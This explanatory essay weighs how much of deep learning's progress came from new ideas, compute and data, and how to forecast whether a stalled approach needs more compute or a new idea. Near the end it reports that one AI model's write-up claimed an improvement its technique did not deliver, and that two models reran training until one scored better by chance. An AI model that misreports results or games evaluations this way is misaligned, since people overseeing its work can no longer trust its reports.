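accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₁ + a₂ (year − 2012) + a₃ log(compute)

D = b₁ + b₂ (year − 2012) + b₃ log(training images)

Here σ is the logistic function, so accuracy is poor if either C or D is low. The terms with the year stand for ideas. The fit gave 0.159 for a₂ and 0.154 for a₃, so a year of new ideas raised C about as much as multiplying compute by 2.8. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave an average doubling time for effective compute of about nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

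The corresponding effect for data, b₂, was small and could have been zero. Unlike convolution and dropout, the ideas of these years seem to have reduced the need for compute much more than the need for data.

These are some of the shares that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated with Shapley values. BiT-L is a large convolutional network, and ViT-e is a large vision transformer.

| Improvement | Ideas | Compute | Data |
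|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change in data |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all the pairs they compared, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed between 25% and 71% of the credit to ideas and between 29% and 50% to compute. They concluded that the two were about equally important overall, but that ideas mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

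The share for ideas includes every improvement in later networks that the amounts of compute and data do not explain, such as better tuning. The formula assumes that ideas arrived at a constant rate. Several quite different sets of values fitted the data almost equally well, and Erdil and Besiroglu had to add assumptions about plausible values to keep the data terms realistic.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

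Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used a similar approach on about 230 language models. They predicted each model's loss L from its number of weights N, the number of tokens D in its training text and its publication date Y:

L = (A / Nᵅ) e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / Dᵝ) e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

With the exponential terms, the same number of weights and tokens gives a lower loss each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

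If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, new ideas contributed as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of that growth came from actual compute. But the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues note that they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain between models in their data.

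"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses Shapley values to attribute between 5% and 40% of the reduction in perplexity to new ideas, depending on which two models are compared. The estimate is 33% for the improvement from a simple recurrent network of 2012 to a transformer of 2018, but only 7% for the improvement from that transformer to GPT-3.

Such a formula can understate the effect of a major new design because it treats all models of the same date as equally efficient. Ideas received only 21% of the credit for the progress from a 2016 LSTM to the 2018 transformer, the pair separated by such a design, because the formula allowed for only two years of average progress. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for transformers, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 46. Hernandez and Brown had found a gain of 61 when they compared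 the 2017 transformer with the 2014 LSTM system on English–French translation.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill raised the more general objection that the statistics assume all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which they do not. If researchers tend to publish small models only when these are unusually efficient, small models will look too good for their size. Compute will then look less useful than it is, and the improvement in methods over the years will seem to be worth more compute than it was. Anson Ho, the language-model study's first author, described the objection in a 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". According to Ho, the bias could run in either direction, and true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated.

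Nearly all the later models were both larger and better designed, so very different estimates of the shares of compute and ideas fit the published results about equally well. More published models would not narrow these estimates much unless they included old designs trained with a lot of compute.

### Ideas that are worth more with more compute

Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models for comparison, starting with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million weights and undoing recent changes one at a time.

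| Newer method and what it replaced | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, not plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes, not the codes of 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function, not GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

Multiplying all the separate reductions in compute, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. But the modern transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, so the reductions overlapped.

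A gain of 7.9 is tiny compared with 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some ideas become more valuable as compute grows, so they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. These curves describe the best loss for each amount of compute C:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 C^(−0.067)

Transformer with the features of 2017: L = 1.9 + 74.9 C^(−0.089)

The constant 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other part falls faster for the transformer. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

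C(LSTM) / C(transformer) ∝ C(transformer)^0.33

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore about doubles the transformer's advantage. The later changes to the transformer, by contrast, barely altered the slope.

A second scale-dependent idea concerns how to divide compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that the number of weights grow as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. 100 times the compute would then mean 29 times as many weights but only 3.5 times as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Correcting the mistake saved more compute as models got larger.

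Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount for notable models in 2023. They also added an estimate from other studies for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other ideas | 2.6 | 12% |
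| **Total** | **3,360** | **100%** |

The two scale-dependent ideas account for 88% of the total gain. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues estimated. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the same ideas would yield roughly a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of chips doubling in speed every two years.

The exact total is very uncertain. The largest networks had under 30 million weights, the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their paper put it at 6,930. However, the two scale-dependent ideas provided most of the gain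 in all these variations.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers had spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published advice on scaling LSTMs. They adjusted the size of the training steps for both designs but could not search all the other settings at every scale. The redesigned recurrent networks of 2024 and 2025 kept up with transformers at much larger scales, so the shallower slope may be specific to the old LSTM rather than common to all recurrent networks.

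When ideas are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit changes with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. If a developer trains ever larger transformers with mixture of experts and never changes the method, its gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because compute grows, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably avoid most of this problem by measuring their progress every few months against a recent model, which leaves little time for compute to grow.

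In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) relies on the earlier version of the LSTM and transformer experiments and concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. Byrnes roughly estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, have probably reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

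The transformer's growing advantage depends on both the idea and the added compute. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without the added compute, which would have achieved much less without the transformer.

### Better training text

Most of these studies count tokens but have no measure of their quality. When a newer model learns more from the same number of tokens, the cause may be a better algorithm or better text, and Ho and colleagues say their formula cannot separate the two. In his newsletter article, Ho doubted that design alone could explain recent progress. He guessed that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and is not radically different in design.

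Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of the difference comes from training text. The language models Llama 2 and Qwen3 have nearly identical designs, but Qwen3 does far better on tests. Millidge attributes this to a larger training set with many more examples of the skills tested. He offers no measurements, but proposes training an old and a new design on both old and new text, with the same compute.

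An experiment of this kind appeared in September 2026. It combined published training recipes (a model's design and settings) from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The oldest collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest drew on the whole web, with a trained classifier selecting useful pages. The experimenters tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice.

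With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7. The effects on test scores were largely additive, as adding one number for the recipe to another for the text explained 88% of the variation between combinations. New recipes therefore did not depend much on new text. Using the newest recipe and text together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or 15 over six years, which is less than the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

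This is a better kind of evidence than a formula fitted to published models, because the experimenters trained the missing combinations. But they used very little compute by current standards, and carefully selected text may help small models most, since these have little room for useless material. Many design changes also let researchers train large models without failures, and experiments on small models cannot measure that benefit. The experimenters measured their gain of 12 on question-answering, while Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts, so we cannot subtract that gain from Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

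It is also debatable whether the improvement should count as data. The newest collection is larger, but much of the work went into choosing pages from the web, which anyone could copy. Using a classifier to select useful text is an idea, just as warping digits was.

Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. For about $73, Karpathy's program nanochat trains a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses that Byrnes chose to fit the total.

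Engineering work on the chips is especially hard to classify. Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. When it buys more chips, communication between them becomes a problem, and the figure falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. We could call that a 1.5-fold gain from ideas, or we could say that the company has more chips and uses them as well as before. Counting both the full speed of the new chips and the engineers' gain would count the same improvement twice.

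### OpenAI's loss figures since 2022

A recent acceleration at OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate the causes, even with a company's own measurements. In November 2026 the company published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

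The measure has the advantage over test scores that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows a model's main training on text, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But new ideas, more compute and better text can all lower the loss, and we cannot tell from the curve alone which of them did.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that involves both ideas and compute. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and also use compute that it had been unable to exploit. If this is right, the sudden change does not mean that researchers suddenly had more ideas. The account is plausible but speculative, since it relies on outside estimates of when OpenAI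 trained its models.

### Extending the estimates to the years before 2012

Ideas may not have had the same share in the revival as in later progress, partly because an idea's value may have been very different on older computers. If we extend the curves of Gundlach and colleagues to smaller amounts of compute, the LSTM and the transformer become equally good at a little under 10¹³ operations, about what a mid-1990s workstation could do in a day. This calculation is crude, because the curves describe runs of 10¹⁶ operations or more. But it illustrates how an idea that reduced the compute needed by a factor of hundreds in 2023 could have been useless to a researcher in 1995, who would have had good reason to drop it.

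Other ideas, such as well-scaled starting weights and the modern methods in Karpathy's re-run, clearly helped at small scales. A formula based on later networks would underestimate how much these ideas helped, because nearly all of those networks already used them.

The later shares are an even worse guide to the role of labelled data. AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on the same ImageNet images, so the shares attribute none of the improvement between them to data. The jump from tens of thousands of labelled images to more than a million happened before the series began.

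## Forecasting whether a stalled approach needs more compute or a new idea

In the 1990s most researchers considered neural networks a failure, and some approach that looks like a failure today may also lack only one thing. Such an approach is compute-limited if it needs more compute, data-limited if it needs more data, and idea-limited if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet. The best way to estimate when progress will resume depends on which of these is missing, and forecasters usually have to guess which one it is.

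### Two models of a restart

A compute-limited approach restarts when a laboratory can afford a convincing demonstration, not as soon as a fast enough machine exists. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of human brainpower. But he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, so AI research would have to wait until computing became cheaper.

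Suppose the demonstration takes F operations and has to finish within T seconds, and hardware costs p dollars for each operation per second. The laboratory then needs a machine that costs K = pF/T. If the price of computing halves every d years and the laboratory can spend B dollars, the wait in years is

t = d · log₂(K / B)

A forecaster in 2000 who knew that the demonstration would be AlexNet, and that training it would take 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, could have calculated how far the price of computing had to fall. That year's Bunyip cluster cost about 94 cents for each million operations per second. At that price, a machine that could train AlexNet in a week would have cost about $730,000. If a laboratory was willing to spend $5,000, the price had to halve a little over seven times.

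The date then depends on the price trend. According to Moravec, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. These rates give dates of 2014, 2011 and 2007. AlexNet appeared in 2012, but the agreement relies heavily on hindsight, because nobody in 2000 knew how many operations the demonstration would take. If prices halved every 18 months, a hundredfold error in that estimate would have moved the date by ten years, and a budget of $50,000 would have made it five years earlier.

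For an idea-limited approach, the simplest assumption is that somebody finds the missing idea with the same probability h every year. The chance that the approach is still stalled after t years is then (1 − h)ᵗ. If h is 3%, half of all such approaches restart within 23 years, and the average wait is 33 years. Because h stays the same, someone who has waited 20 years still has an even chance of waiting another 23.

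### How little silence reveals

A forecaster who waits to see whether more compute revives a stalled approach will gather evidence very slowly. If compute keeps growing and the approach still doesn't improve, a lack of compute was probably not the problem.

Suppose we start with even odds. If the approach is compute-limited, we don't know how much compute it needs, so we let the threshold lie anywhere in the next six powers of ten, with equal probability for each. Compute grows tenfold every five years, which is the same as doubling every 18 months, so it takes 30 years to cover the range. If the approach is idea-limited, the yearly chance of the idea is 3%. After t years without a restart, Bayes' rule gives

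P(compute-limited) = (1 − t/30) / [(1 − t/30) + 0.97ᵗ]

| Years without a restart | Chance of this if compute-limited | Chance of this if idea-limited | Probability that the approach is compute-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 86% | 49% |
| 10 | 67% | 74% | 47% |
| 15 | 50% | 63% | 44% |
| 20 | 33% | 54% | 38% |
| 25 | 17% | 47% | 26% |

After 15 years, compute has grown a thousandfold and passed half of the possible thresholds at which a compute-limited approach would start working. But an idea-limited approach would also have restarted by then in 37% of cases, so the continued lack of success is only slightly more surprising if compute was the problem.

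With a wider range of possible thresholds, a continued stall can even be evidence that an approach needs more compute. If the threshold could lie anywhere in the next twelve powers of ten, a compute-limited approach would still be stalled after 15 years in 75% of cases, and a stall of that length would raise the probability that compute is the limit to 54%.

The calculation also assumes that researchers use the growing compute. Moravec argued that for a long time they did not. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs still ran on machines that performed about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Research budgets shrank, the number of groups grew, and researchers used falling prices to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. If compute doesn't grow, an approach limited by compute is certain to stay stalled, so 30 years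 without progress would raise the probability that compute is the limit from 50% to 71%. This is somewhat overstated, since slow computers probably make ideas harder to find too. Still, a forecaster should count the growth in compute that researchers have applied to the approach, not just the years.

### Tests that reveal more

Running an experiment can be more informative than waiting. A result that is twice as likely when an approach is limited by ideas as when it is limited by compute shifts the odds as much as about 22 years without progress in the example above. The table lists four tests and what a forecaster in 2000 would have found by applying them to neural networks.

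| Test | Result that suggests compute or data | Result that suggests a missing idea | Neural networks in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the network and its training set together | Error keeps falling | Error stops falling | Error still falling in speech recognition |
| Compare errors on training examples and new examples | Errors mainly on new examples, or fewer training errors in a larger network | Many training errors at any size | Digit networks overfitted; deep plain networks could not fit the data |
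| Build a small version | It works | It fails even on easy tasks | Worked on digits and backgammon |
| Repair a known fault without adding compute | Little change | Immediate improvement | Few repairs available |

The speech networks of 1998 were still improving when researchers enlarged them, and Ellis and Morgan wrote that they continued to be surprised at how well such a simple system worked. But improvement was slow. About 15 times as much computation per pass had removed 18% of the errors. At that rate, halving the errors would have needed 14,000 times as much, which would have taken about 21 years to become available if compute grew tenfold every five years. More compute would probably have helped, but deeper networks with more output categories brought a large improvement much sooner.

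Some methods can't be improved much by adding compute. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 models because there was no standard way to improve a single model by giving it much more compute. Yudkowsky argues that one could have guessed early on that support vector machines would never lead to human-level AI, since their results did not keep improving with more compute.

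This reasoning is sound for a method as it stands, but a new idea can change how well the method scales. For example, the random cosine features introduced in 2007 let kernel methods such as support vector machines learn from far more examples. Yudkowsky also says that in 2006, wider neural networks did not help much and deeper ones did not work. The first claim is too strong given the speech results, and so is the second, because convolutional networks with several layers already worked.

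Comparing training errors with errors on new examples can show which resource is missing. LeCun's 1989 digit network did much better on its training digits than on new ones, so more labelled data or any idea that reduced overfitting was likely to help. It is harder to predict when a data-limited approach will succeed than when a compute-limited one will, because success may depend on whether someone like Fei-Fei Li decides to collect the data.

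If a network makes many errors on its own training examples, it may be too small, or the training method may be failing. A forecaster can tell which by training a larger network for longer. If the errors persist, the approach probably needs a new idea rather than more compute. Glorot and Bengio's network with five layers of logistic units learned nothing useful because its training signal faded, and more units per layer would probably not have changed that. A forecaster who ran this experiment in 2000 would have correctly concluded that plain deep networks needed a new idea, while convolutional networks on digits mostly needed data.

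A small version that works is evidence that the method is basically sound. But in the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert doubted that networks which had solved small problems would solve large ones. The doubt was reasonable. Small problems are sometimes so easy that almost any method can solve them, and the learning method that succeeded in backgammon did much worse in chess and Go. For convolutional networks, the doubt turned out to be wrong, since much the same design worked on digits and then on photographs.

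Success at several sizes is therefore better evidence than success at one. Moravec describes such a series for robot vision. At 1 MIPS, programs could track a white line or a spot. At 10 MIPS they could follow complex grey patches well enough to guide missiles, and at 100 MIPS they could follow roads. This makes it plausible that robot vision was limited by compute, although the programs also improved. According to Moravec, the best programs at 1 MIPS were finely handcrafted, while those at 100 MIPS had many settings that learning programs adjusted better than people could.

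The most direct way to test whether an approach lacks an idea is to fix a known fault and see whether results improve, but this requires already having the fix. When Karpathy re-ran the 1989 digit network, modern methods cut its error by more than half without a larger network or more labelled digits. Few of those methods existed in 2000, and a forecaster then could not have treated their absence as evidence that a lack of compute was the problem.

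Even when a new idea fixes a stalled approach, more compute might also have fixed it. ReLUs made a small network train six times faster, but at tenfold growth every five years, computers would have provided the same speed-up in less than four years.

Suppose our forecaster in 2000 looked only at convolutional networks, and judged that continued improvement with size and success in small versions were each twice as likely if the approach lacked compute or data as if it needed a new idea. If the two results were independent, the probability that the approach lacked compute or data would rise from 50% to 80%. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because a method that works at a small size is also more likely to improve with size. Even so, the forecaster would have learned more from two experiments that took weeks than from 15 years of waiting.

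### Results that mislead

An approach that still improves with more compute can look as if it has reached its limit because its error curve flattens. Suppose that every doubling of compute removes 10% of the remaining errors. An error rate of 40% then falls to 36%, 32.4% and 29.2%. Each doubling brings a smaller gain than the one before, so the curve flattens on an ordinary graph, although the improvement never stops. On logarithmic scales, the same numbers form a straight line. Ellis and Morgan's remark about diminishing returns for their largest networks is therefore not enough to show that their approach was near its limit.

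A curve can also flatten because researchers have increased only one of the things that matter. With 300 hours of speech, Maas and colleagues gained almost nothing from a network more than five times as large, which showed that they needed more speech to benefit from a larger network. Researchers can also divide their compute badly between network size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that language models grow much faster than their training texts. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced this mistake partly to the small networks in the original experiments. A company that followed the advice would have seen its progress slow for a reason unrelated to the limits of transformers.

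In 2021, Yudkowsky mostly suspected that the exact design of OpenAI's GPT models, scaled up with the training methods of the time, would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. Later evidence counts against this. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded in 2026 that the relationship between compute and performance had mostly held, and METR found that OpenAI's loss was falling faster in 2026 than before. But developers have also changed the design and the training since 2021, so this isn't a strict test of his claim.

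Scale-dependent ideas can also mislead because a test on a small computer may show no benefit. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. They estimate that the factor was about 77 at 2017 compute levels. A researcher who tried the transformer only at a very small size could reasonably have decided that it solved nothing. Small tests can also overstate an idea's benefit. Elaborate smoothing formulas for word-count models helped a lot with small amounts of text and much less with very large amounts.

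Comparing the old method and the new one at three or four sizes reduces both risks, because the forecaster can see whether the gap between them grows with size. But the largest size a laboratory can afford may still be too small, and then the forecaster may not be able to tell an approach that needs more compute from one whose missing idea has already been published and dismissed.

### Forecasts based on compute

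People have long disagreed about whether AI as a whole lacks compute or ideas. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser in the 1970s, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI. McCarthy joked that the field still needed the breakthroughs of two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Many researchers seem to have agreed with McCarthy. *Timing Technology*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, quotes a 1970 report by the AI researcher Donald Michie, based on a 1969 poll. Most respondents expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years, and Michie reported "fair agreement that the chief obstacles are not hardware limitations". Branwen replies that computers were too slow by a factor of at least a million. The success of deep learning shows that hardware was a huge limitation in 1970, but it may not have been the only one, since backpropagation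 became popular only in 1986.

Moravec based his forecast on the human retina, which processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and detects edges and movement at every point. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In 1998 Moravec expected cheap machines to have this much computing power in the 2020s.

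The hardware arrived roughly on time. In the mid-2020s, graphics cards for home computers, priced at about $2,000, reached about 10¹⁴ operations a second. This confirms the price trend, but it isn't evidence about whether 10¹⁴ operations a second are enough for human-level intelligence, or how long it takes to find the right program once the hardware exists.

Moravec's dates also depended on who would pay. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect enough chips in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on such a project and expected a suitable supercomputer in about 20 years. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to be powerful enough by about 2020 or 2030. He later raised his estimate of the power needed tenfold, but the price of computing had fallen faster than he had expected, so the date hardly changed.

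The best-known recent forecast is a 2020 report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train transformative AI, roughly AI that could change the world as much as human-level machines would. Some of her estimates started from the computation in a human brain, and one from all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the estimates and used them to forecast when developers would have enough compute, allowing for better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

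In a 2021 essay replying to this report, Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot. As researchers learn more, they need less compute, so human-level AI will arrive when the falling requirement meets the rising supply. We can't predict when that will happen from the supply alone. In the two models above, a new idea lowers F, so a stalled approach can restart without waiting for cheaper computers.

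Yudkowsky also rejects the comparison with biology, because he expects brains and chips to use computation as differently as they use energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI by asking when computers could have 20 watts of power, because we know how differently chips use energy.

Yudkowsky tested Cotra's method on two past cases and plainly thought it gave the wrong answer in both. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. That would mean a language model built only with methods known before the transformer could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with about twice the compute. It would also mean a program built with the methods of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top players in 2016.

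Gundlach and colleagues' results support him on language. If the transformer needed 77 times less compute than an LSTM in 2017, the assumed factor of two was far too small, and this one idea was equivalent to more than nine years of compute growth at tenfold every five years. The figure is extrapolated from small networks, but it would have to be almost 40 times too high for the assumption to hold. The Go example is harder to judge. Researchers in 2006 already had convolutional networks and backpropagation, so the outcome depends on how much they could have learned about training deep networks from more compute alone.

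Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review found that Cotra erred mainly in estimating the rate of progress, not in using compute as a measure. The review relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which used Epoch AI data.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the error in effective compute came from algorithms. At constant rates, effective compute would take about 22 years to grow a trillionfold with Cotra's figure and about 12 years with the other figure.

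Cotra had based her assumption mostly on Hernandez and Brown's study of the compute needed to train networks to match AlexNet, which implied that efficiency rose by about 70% a year. She lowered this to 30% because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. But AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, so the study understated progress on harder ones. She had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

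When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of Cotra's model, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030. We should treat this date with some caution, as it has yet to be tested. The threefold gain from algorithms is also very uncertain, and if much of it comes from scale-dependent ideas, it would shrink when compute grows more slowly.

Yudkowsky's record is mixed as well. As a teenager in 1999, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level, which he treats as a mistake in his essay. In 2021 he did not expect mixture of experts to lead anywhere, although he was only using it as an illustration. It became a standard part of large language models, cutting compute by an estimated factor of two. Most current forecasts suggest he was right that Cotra's median was too late. But his main reason was that researchers would find a new paradigm before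 2050, and according to Astral Codex Ten, that had not happened by 2026. Faster progress within deep learning had moved the forecast dates earlier instead.

Branwen is sceptical of all precise dates, arguing in his essay that people often foresee correctly what technology will do but almost never when. Videophones, smartphones and virtual reality all failed repeatedly before they succeeded. Price trends help with forecasting, but somebody also has to notice that a technology has become feasible. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, said that someone could have built its headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody had noticed. Similarly, a university group could probably have trained something like AlexNet a few years before 2012.

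Asking the researchers concerned is also risky because, as Luckey points out, few people want to publish a paper concluding that their field is useless for now and that they should not have a job for 20 years.

Branwen recommends retrying failed ideas, but less and less often, instead of trying to pick the right year. The model is Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options with unknown rewards. It picks each option with a probability equal to the current estimated chance that the option is the best. A failure makes an option less likely to be tried again, but its probability never reaches zero. If the rewards can change over time, as they do when computers get cheaper, it makes sense to keep testing old failures at a low rate.

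Periodic retesting suits the calculation above, in which a lack of results was only weak evidence. If a laboratory repeats a promising experiment each time its compute has grown tenfold, it will discover a compute-limited approach at most about five years late, and two or three years late on average. Running one experiment every five years usually takes far less than would be lost by abandoning an approach that would have worked.

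### When AI systems do the research

Assuming a constant yearly chance of a new idea is unrealistic if the number of researchers changes a lot, and AI systems may soon add to that number. If they raised the chance from 3% to 9% a year, the median wait for a missing idea would fall from 23 years to about seven. After 15 years without a restart, the probability that the approach was compute-limited would be 67% instead of 44%, because a missing idea would probably have turned up by then.

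AI systems already contribute smaller improvements. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Four recent improvements in the contest are marked as AI-assisted. Human researchers contributed some of the deeper improvements, such as Muon, a training algorithm that cut training time by 21% in 2024.

Whole research projects are harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by Epoch AI that comes close to measuring the supply of ideas. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. It compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that technique or had internet access.

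OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by adapting known methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a technique that brought no improvement, although the model's write-up reported one. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, so people had to check the results before using them.

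Newer models did better, but they had probably learned about the human technique during training and still did not fully match it. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as finding one. The test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye note that the models scored far better than those of a year earlier would have. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two other case studies, but noted that agents make progress where success is easy to verify.

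Even a large supply of AI researchers might not find every kind of idea quickly. Epoch AI points out that if the most valuable ideas are scale-dependent, fast progress may be hard without more training compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. It also predicts that AI systems will at first find new techniques harder to use than old ones, because people have written millions of posts and programs about the transformer and none about whatever replaces it.
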